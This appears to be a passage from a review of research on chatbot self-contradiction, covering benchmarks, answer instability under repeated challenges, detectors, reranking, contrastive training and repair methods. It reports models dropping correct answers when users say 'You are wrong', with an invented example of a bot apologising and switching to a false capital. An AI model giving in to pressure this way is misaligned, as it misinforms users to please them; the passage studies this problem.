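The probe set has only six sessions, and Shil and Samui designed each one around a particular part of their own system. They don't explain how many test cases each percentage is based on. One of the pairs for drift is "I wash dirty dishes" and "I sweep the kitchen floor", which don't contradict each other. The judge was also at a disadvantage, because it was prompted to give a general quality rating from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict on contradictions. The results are good evidence that each check works as intended, since removing it makes performance worse, but poor evidence that the system would beat a well-instructed judge in ordinary chat.

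SKG-Eval costs 71 cents per 1,000 turns, compared with about $27 for the judge. Part of that saving comes from using a small model for extraction, but a small model could also work as a judge. Shil and Samui report that SKG-Eval stays accurate in conversations of more than 30 turns, but they tested this on *MultiChallenge*, where conversations average five turns, so very few can be that long.

### How well current systems stand by their answers

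*MultiChallenge* is more useful as a test of chatbots than of detectors. On its leaderboard in spring 2026, the top overall scores were 75.5% for Muse Spark, 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.2% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Those scores combine four abilities, and only one, self-coherence, concerns standing by earlier answers. A model could fail every self-coherence test and still score 75% or more overall. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) report that newer models have become much better at remembering instructions and users' details, while self-coherence remains "stubbornly difficult". They don't give an average for it, but every model in their top ten scored above about 38%.

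The benchmark is deliberately hard. It includes only conversations that at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed, so these rates don't measure how often chatbots contradict themselves in ordinary use.

Its scoring method is also relevant to detectors. When judges read the raw conversation and decided whether the last reply was acceptable, they agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time. When a person first wrote a yes/no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts, agreement rose to 93%. But the person writing the question has already worked out what would count as a mistake, which leaves only the easy part to the judge.

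Spoken conversation seems to be harder. *Audio MultiChallenge* gives each model a recorded conversation and judges its reply to the last message. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best overall score, 54.7%, but passed only 41.0% of the self-coherence tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, had the best self-coherence score, 54.2%. Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* lists 83 self-coherence tests, so the gap between the two models is 11 conversations.

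Average self-coherence across all models fell from 33.3% when the user had spoken for up to a minute to 20.0% when they had spoken for three to five minutes. The number of turns made little difference to overall scores. However, the earlier replies in each recording came from GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most models were tested for consistency with another model's answers.

OpenAI reports that its voice model GPT-Realtime-2 scored 13.8 points higher overall than its predecessor. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2, Real-Time Translation and Whisper Audio APIs* gives the scores as 48.5% and 34.7% respectively. Neither source gives a separate score for self-coherence.

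### When a changed answer is a correction

In many of the self-coherence tests, a user questions something the model got right. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. They asked models multiple-choice questions and then sent the same short challenge nine times, without any new information. This table shows how accuracy on about 3,000 maths problems changed between the first answer and the worst later turn.

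| Challenge | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Repetition alone doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini without a challenge, its accuracy changed by at most 2.8 points.

Stronger models varied a lot. In a version that added a reworded question to each challenge, "You are wrong" lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's maths score from 80.4% to 50.0%, but GPT-4o's general knowledge score only from 89.5% to 84.1%. All of these models are now old, and real users rarely send the same challenge nine times.

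He and colleagues found that a simple model predicts the decline well. Let *p* be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong on the next turn, and *q* the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If *a* is the current accuracy, then:

next accuracy = *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

Accuracy stops changing when as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which happens when accuracy is *q* / (*p* + *q*).

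Changes in accuracy greatly understate how often a model reverses itself. Suppose *p* is 10%, *q* is 5% and the model starts at 40% accuracy. After one challenge its accuracy is 39%, but 7% of its answers have changed, with 4% going from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Accuracy eventually settles at 33%, but almost 7% of answers still change on every turn.

Not all of those reversals are self-contradictions. A model that finds a mistake when asked to think again should change its answer, even if the user has offered no new evidence. But ending up with the right answer doesn't prove that the model found a mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy started at about 10% and rose by roughly two points under repeated challenges. He and colleagues point out that randomly switching answers could produce such a rise.

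These invented replies to "Are you sure?" separate the main cases.

| First answer | Second answer | Reasonable label |
|---|---|---|
| "Australia's capital is Sydney." | "No, I was wrong. Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra." | Correction |
| "Australia's capital is Sydney." | "Yes, it's Canberra." | Self-contradiction, although the second answer is right |
| "Australia's capital is Canberra." | "Sorry, you're right. It's Sydney." | Self-contradiction under pressure |

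The apology in the last row might satisfy Tang and colleagues, who only ask for an open acknowledgement, but *Audio MultiChallenge* counts a reversal as a failure if the model has no justification for it. The second rule seems better here, because the bot gave up a correct answer for no reason and the user is now misinformed. A correction still needs an acknowledgement, because without one the user can't tell which answer to believe.

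A detector that followed this rule would have to find the conflict, check whether the bot admitted to it, and decide whether the bot had a good reason. A record of claims helps only with the first step, and the two systems above could get the other two wrong. SKG-Eval looks for signs of revision only in the user's message, so it would still penalize a bot for an honest correction. If the user wrote, "You're wrong, change your answer," the word "change" might cause the system not to penalize a bot that gave in.

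*VISTA* discards a new claim that it labels as contradicted and keeps the earlier one on record, which is a problem when the earlier claim was false. Suppose a bot has claimed to own a beagle and later writes, "Sorry, I'm a chatbot, so I don't have a dog." If the system labels the new claim as contradicted, the beagle stays on record, and the system could flag another contradiction each time the bot truthfully repeats that it has no dog.

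## Using detectors to prevent or repair contradictions

A detector is useful in a working chatbot only if acting on its output improves the conversation. Developers can use one to choose among possible replies, to train the chatbot, or to repair a contradiction after it occurs. Researchers report large improvements from all three uses, but they usually measure those improvements with another detector, or even the same one.

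### Choosing among several replies

Nie and colleagues tried reranking on a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. The bot writes several candidate replies, the researchers' pairwise detector compares each one with the bot's earlier messages, and the bot sends the candidate the detector rates least contradictory.

The detector's many false alarms matter little if another good candidate reply is available, but the method takes a lot of computation. Checking 40 candidates against 14 of the bot's earlier messages requires 560 comparisons before the bot can answer.

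The researchers took conversations between people and BlenderBot and had the bot write new replies. In half of the test cases, the original reply was a contradiction, so the rates in this table are much higher than in ordinary chat.

| How the bot writes its replies | Contradictions according to the detector | Contradictions according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search with reranking | 22.7% | 32.0% |
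| Sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Sampling with reranking | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| Sample-and-rank | 29.6% | 29.0% |

Beam search looks for the most probable replies, while sampling picks each word partly at random. Sample-and-rank samples 20 replies and keeps the one to which the bot assigns the highest probability, without using the detector.

Reranking reduced the number of contradictions the detector flagged less with beam search than with sampling, because the beam search candidates were too similar. When the top candidate was a contradiction, many of the others repeated it in slightly different words. Sampling produces more variety, so at least one candidate nearly always passed the detector's check.

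According to human evaluators, reranking with a detector removed about a fifth of the contradictions from sampled replies and a sixth from beam-search replies. Switching from beam search to sample-and-rank removed about a quarter without any detector, so a developer could reasonably try that first.

### Scoring replies with the detector that chose them

Before reranking, the detector and people roughly agreed on how many replies were contradictory. Afterwards, the detector flagged 1.1% of the replies generated by sampling, while people flagged 25.6%. Even if every reply the detector flagged was a real contradiction, it missed about 96% of the contradictions that people found. On ordinary bot messages, the same detector had missed only about 26%.

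Reranking removes the contradictions the detector can recognise and leaves the ones it can't. The detector itself didn't get worse in between. A detector that can't count the ages will miss the contradiction from the bot that said it had two daughters and then gave three ages, both when it reranks replies and when it scores the results. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the detector's figures over-optimistic.

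Using a different detector for the final score helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two detectors trained on the same examples are likely to miss many of the same contradictions.

### Training on contradictory replies

Reranking leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, so the bot goes on producing contradictions for the detector to reject. An alternative is to train the bot on examples of what not to write. Ordinary training makes each word of a good reply more probable by minimising −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for each word of a bad reply:

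penalty = −log(1 − *p*)

Suppose a bot has said that it owns a beagle, and the training data contains the contradictory reply "I don't have a dog." The penalty is 2.30 if the model gives "don't" a probability of 0.9 after "I", and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.1. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus a constant times the penalty, and the constant sets how much the contradictory replies matter.

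Researchers first used this loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. In 2020, Margaret Li and colleagues applied it to contradictions, using the Dialogue NLI data. According to Nie and colleagues, Li's team reported perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text, but not how often the trained bots contradicted themselves.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, supply such a comparison and introduce a different penalty. For each word of a bad reply, the CRINGE loss picks an alternative from the words the model currently considers most likely in that position. It then compares their scores, which the model later converts into probabilities:

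penalty = log(1 + exp(*s*₋ − *s*₊))

Here *s*₋ is the score of the bad word and *s*₊ is the score of the alternative. If "don't" scores 5 and the alternative "feed" scores 4, the penalty is 1.31. If training lowers the score of "don't" to 2, the penalty falls to 0.13. Unlikelihood training only makes the bad word less likely, whereas CRINGE also makes a particular replacement more likely.

The replacement word comes from the model itself, so it may be no better. If the model replaces "don't" with "never", training could encourage "I never had a dog." Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model can already suggest reasonable words. Both losses also penalise every word of a contradictory reply, including harmless ones such as "a".

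In the second round of the full CRINGE method, the trained bot writes new replies to the training dialogues, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the bot trains again on the larger collection.

DIRECTOR, which Kushal Arora and colleagues introduced earlier in 2022, builds the classifier into the chatbot. One part of the model estimates how likely each possible next word is, and another estimates how acceptable that word is. The bot combines the two estimates to choose a word. This avoids running a separate detector, but it requires changing the model's structure, while CRINGE changes only the training.

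Adolphs and colleagues compared these training methods on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, using DECODE's contradictory and clean dialogues. They took the figures for reranking and PACER from Arora and colleagues' paper. Both methods use a separate classifier while the bot is replying. The table shows how often a classifier judged the bot's replies to DECODE's test dialogues contradictory. It also shows how closely the bot's replies in a separate set of conversations matched the wording of human replies, to check that the bot hadn't become too generic.

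| Method | Contradictory replies | Word overlap with human replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 20.7% | 18.0 |
| Reranking | 13.0% | 17.1 |
| PACER, which guides the wording of each reply | 8.5% | 17.7 |
| Unlikelihood training | 7.7% | 18.0 |
| DIRECTOR | 5.3% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 4.7% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 3.5% | 18.4 |

The paper also reports that DIRECTOR and one round of CRINGE both produced contradictions less than 4% of the time on the validation dialogues. The researchers used those dialogues to compare training settings, so the result probably overstates the methods' performance slightly. On the test dialogues, only the two-round version of CRINGE was below 4%.

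The word-overlap check matters because a bot can avoid contradictions by giving vague replies such as "That's nice." Overlap fell slightly with reranking and DIRECTOR but not with CRINGE, so there is no sign that CRINGE reduced contradictions by making the bot vague.

The contradiction rates have the same weakness as the detector's count in the reranking experiment, because the second round of CRINGE apparently trained the bot to satisfy the classifier that later scored it. In a parallel experiment on toxic language, Adolphs and colleagues used one classifier both to label the bot's new replies during training and to score the final results, and they seem to have done the same for contradictions.

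Training a bot on DECODE may add to the problem, because the bot could learn to avoid the crowd workers' style as well as their contradictions. A classifier that had learned to associate that style with contradiction would then score the bot better for both changes.

Adolphs and colleagues also scored the replies for toxic language with an unrelated tool, and CRINGE still did well. But they measured contradiction rates with only the one classifier. CRINGE may well reduce contradictions, but a person would probably find a rate higher than 3.5%. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the number of contradictions found by the detector fell by 96%, while the number found by people fell by only 20%.

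### Rewriting a contradictory reply

Another approach is to correct a reply after the bot has written it. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* uses two language models for this. The first checks a dialogue for contradictions and explains any it finds. The second takes the dialogue and the explanation and rewrites the contradictory part.

In one example, a chatbot says it can't handle even mildly spicy dishes, then says it eats spicy food almost every day. The system can change the later message to match the earlier one, or it can change both. Only the first option works in a live chat, because the user has already read the earlier message.

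Changing a later message to match an earlier one is also risky when the earlier one is false. If a bot says that Australia's capital is Sydney and then drafts a reply naming Canberra, this repair would replace the right answer with the wrong one.

The researchers trained the first model on about 9,700 short dialogues, roughly half of them contradictory, with an explanation for each contradictory one. They report the following results for rewriting with LLaMA2-7B, the most successful of the fine-tuned models.

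| Version | Dialogues still flagged as contradictory |
|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 49.3% |
| Original model | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 5.1% |
| Fine-tuned model that also receives the explanation | 3.9% |

These figures also came from a detector, in this case a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on the same collection. It was 97.4% accurate on the collection's test dialogues, up from 63.8% before fine-tuning. However, ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the clean ones came from existing collections of human conversations, so the detector may partly be recognising ChatGPT's writing. If so, it could miss a contradiction that remained after another model rewrote the dialogue in a different style.

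The researchers themselves say that their system is expensive to use in real dialogue and better suited to assisting detection.

### Asking what the speaker meant

A bot can withhold or rewrite its own contradictory reply, but it can't rewrite the user's messages. In *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) therefore studied how one speaker can ask the other to clarify a contradiction. Their dataset, CIDER, contains 27,180 Chinese dialogues. For each one, an annotator continued an existing conversation with a message that contradicted an earlier one, explained the conflict, and wrote a question from the other speaker to resolve it.

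Suppose someone says that they went to the supermarket yesterday, and then that they have stayed at home for the past four days. A suitable response is to ask, "So were you home yesterday or did you go to the supermarket?" A detector alone can't repair the contradiction, because nothing in the conversation shows which statement is true.

Not all of the examples need a clarifying question. In one, a speaker says they especially like the volleyball player Zhu Ting, then says they now like her a bit less because of recent rumours. The other asks whether they like her or not. But the first speaker has openly changed their mind and given a reason, so most people would probably see no contradiction.

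Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could write such questions. The researchers read 100 questions from each model in each setting and counted how many clarified the conflict.

| Model | Given only the two conflicting messages | Given the whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on CIDER | 56 | 36 |
| BART, also given the annotator's explanation | 91 | 82 |
| ChatGPT | 76 | 64 |
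| GPT-4 | 92 | 79 |

BART often asked about the wrong thing. When a user wanted coffee because they were sleepy and then suggested Chinese tea, it asked whether they were really sleepy. Giving BART the explanation nearly solved this problem, but the explanation already stated what each message meant and why they conflicted, so BART had much less to work out.

Ranking the models by BLEU, which measures overlap with the annotators' wording, would have put the wrong one first. BART scored 28.2 and GPT-4 scored 10.8 when given the two messages. In one case, the annotator asked whether the user wanted hot pot or barbecue. BART asked, "Do you really want to eat hot pot or not?", which shares many words with the annotator's question but leaves out the barbecue. GPT-4 mentioned both foods, but its wording differed from the annotator's.

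The models' task was easier than a working chatbot's because their instructions stated that there was a contradiction. When the models had to judge whole dialogues without this information, GPT-4 found 82% of the contradictions, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 37% of the consistent dialogues. A RoBERTa model trained on CIDER found 92% and flagged about 11%.

Even a false-alarm rate of 11% would be a nuisance. Kamoi and colleagues' small sample suggests that users contradict themselves in roughly one message in 30. At that rate, the RoBERTa model would prompt three or four needless questions for each useful one, and GPT-4 would prompt about 13. Newer models may do better than this 2023 version of GPT-4, but they would need a very low false-alarm rate to avoid annoying people.

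RoBERTa's advantage may not hold outside CIDER, either. Annotators wrote the contradictory endings, while the clean endings came from the original conversations, so the model could again have learned to tell them apart by style. On *CDCONV*, whose replies all came from chatbots, RoBERTa found only 15% of the contradictions. *CDCONV* includes two kinds of contradiction that CIDER lacks, but they make up only about 30% of its contradictions, too few to explain most of the drop. A version trained on pairs of messages instead of whole dialogues found 69%.

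### People's conversations with a reranked chatbot

In the ABC-Eval study, people marked the errors, which provides a check that doesn't depend on a detector's score. One of its four bots, Blender-Decode, used Nie and colleagues' reranking method.

Reranking didn't solve the problem of contradictions, since Finch and colleagues describe consistency problems as prevalent in all four bots. Partner contradictions were about as common as self-contradictions overall, and users could expect one commonsense contradiction in every five to seven responses.

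Reranking was unlikely to help with those other errors, because its detector compares the bot's new message only with the bot's earlier ones. It can't detect that a message wrongly assumes the user has a dog, or that it wrongly says puppies hatch. If no candidate contradicts the bot's earlier messages but one conflicts with what the user said, the detector provides no basis for ranking that one lower.

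The differences between the bots loosely fit this explanation. Five of the six pairs of bots differed significantly in self-contradiction, so Blender-Decode must have differed from at least two of the other three. Only one pair differed significantly in partner contradiction, so Blender-Decode did not differ significantly from at least two of the others. But these counts don't show which bot in a pair did better.

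A low rate of self-contradiction would not prove that reranking worked, either, because the study didn't include the same bot without it. Blender2 is a later model with other changes, and the remaining two bots work quite differently. Finch and colleagues designed the study to compare ways of evaluating chatbots, not to test reranking, so Nie and colleagues' human judgements are still the best evidence of what reranking does.

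The reduction of about a fifth that those judges found would be hard to notice in ordinary chat. If a bot contradicts itself in 5% of its responses, the reduction would lower that rate to 4%, or about one fewer self-contradiction in every seven 30-turn conversations. It would also be hard to measure. Each bot in the ABC-Eval study wrote about 1,500 responses, and at that sample size, an observed rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6%.
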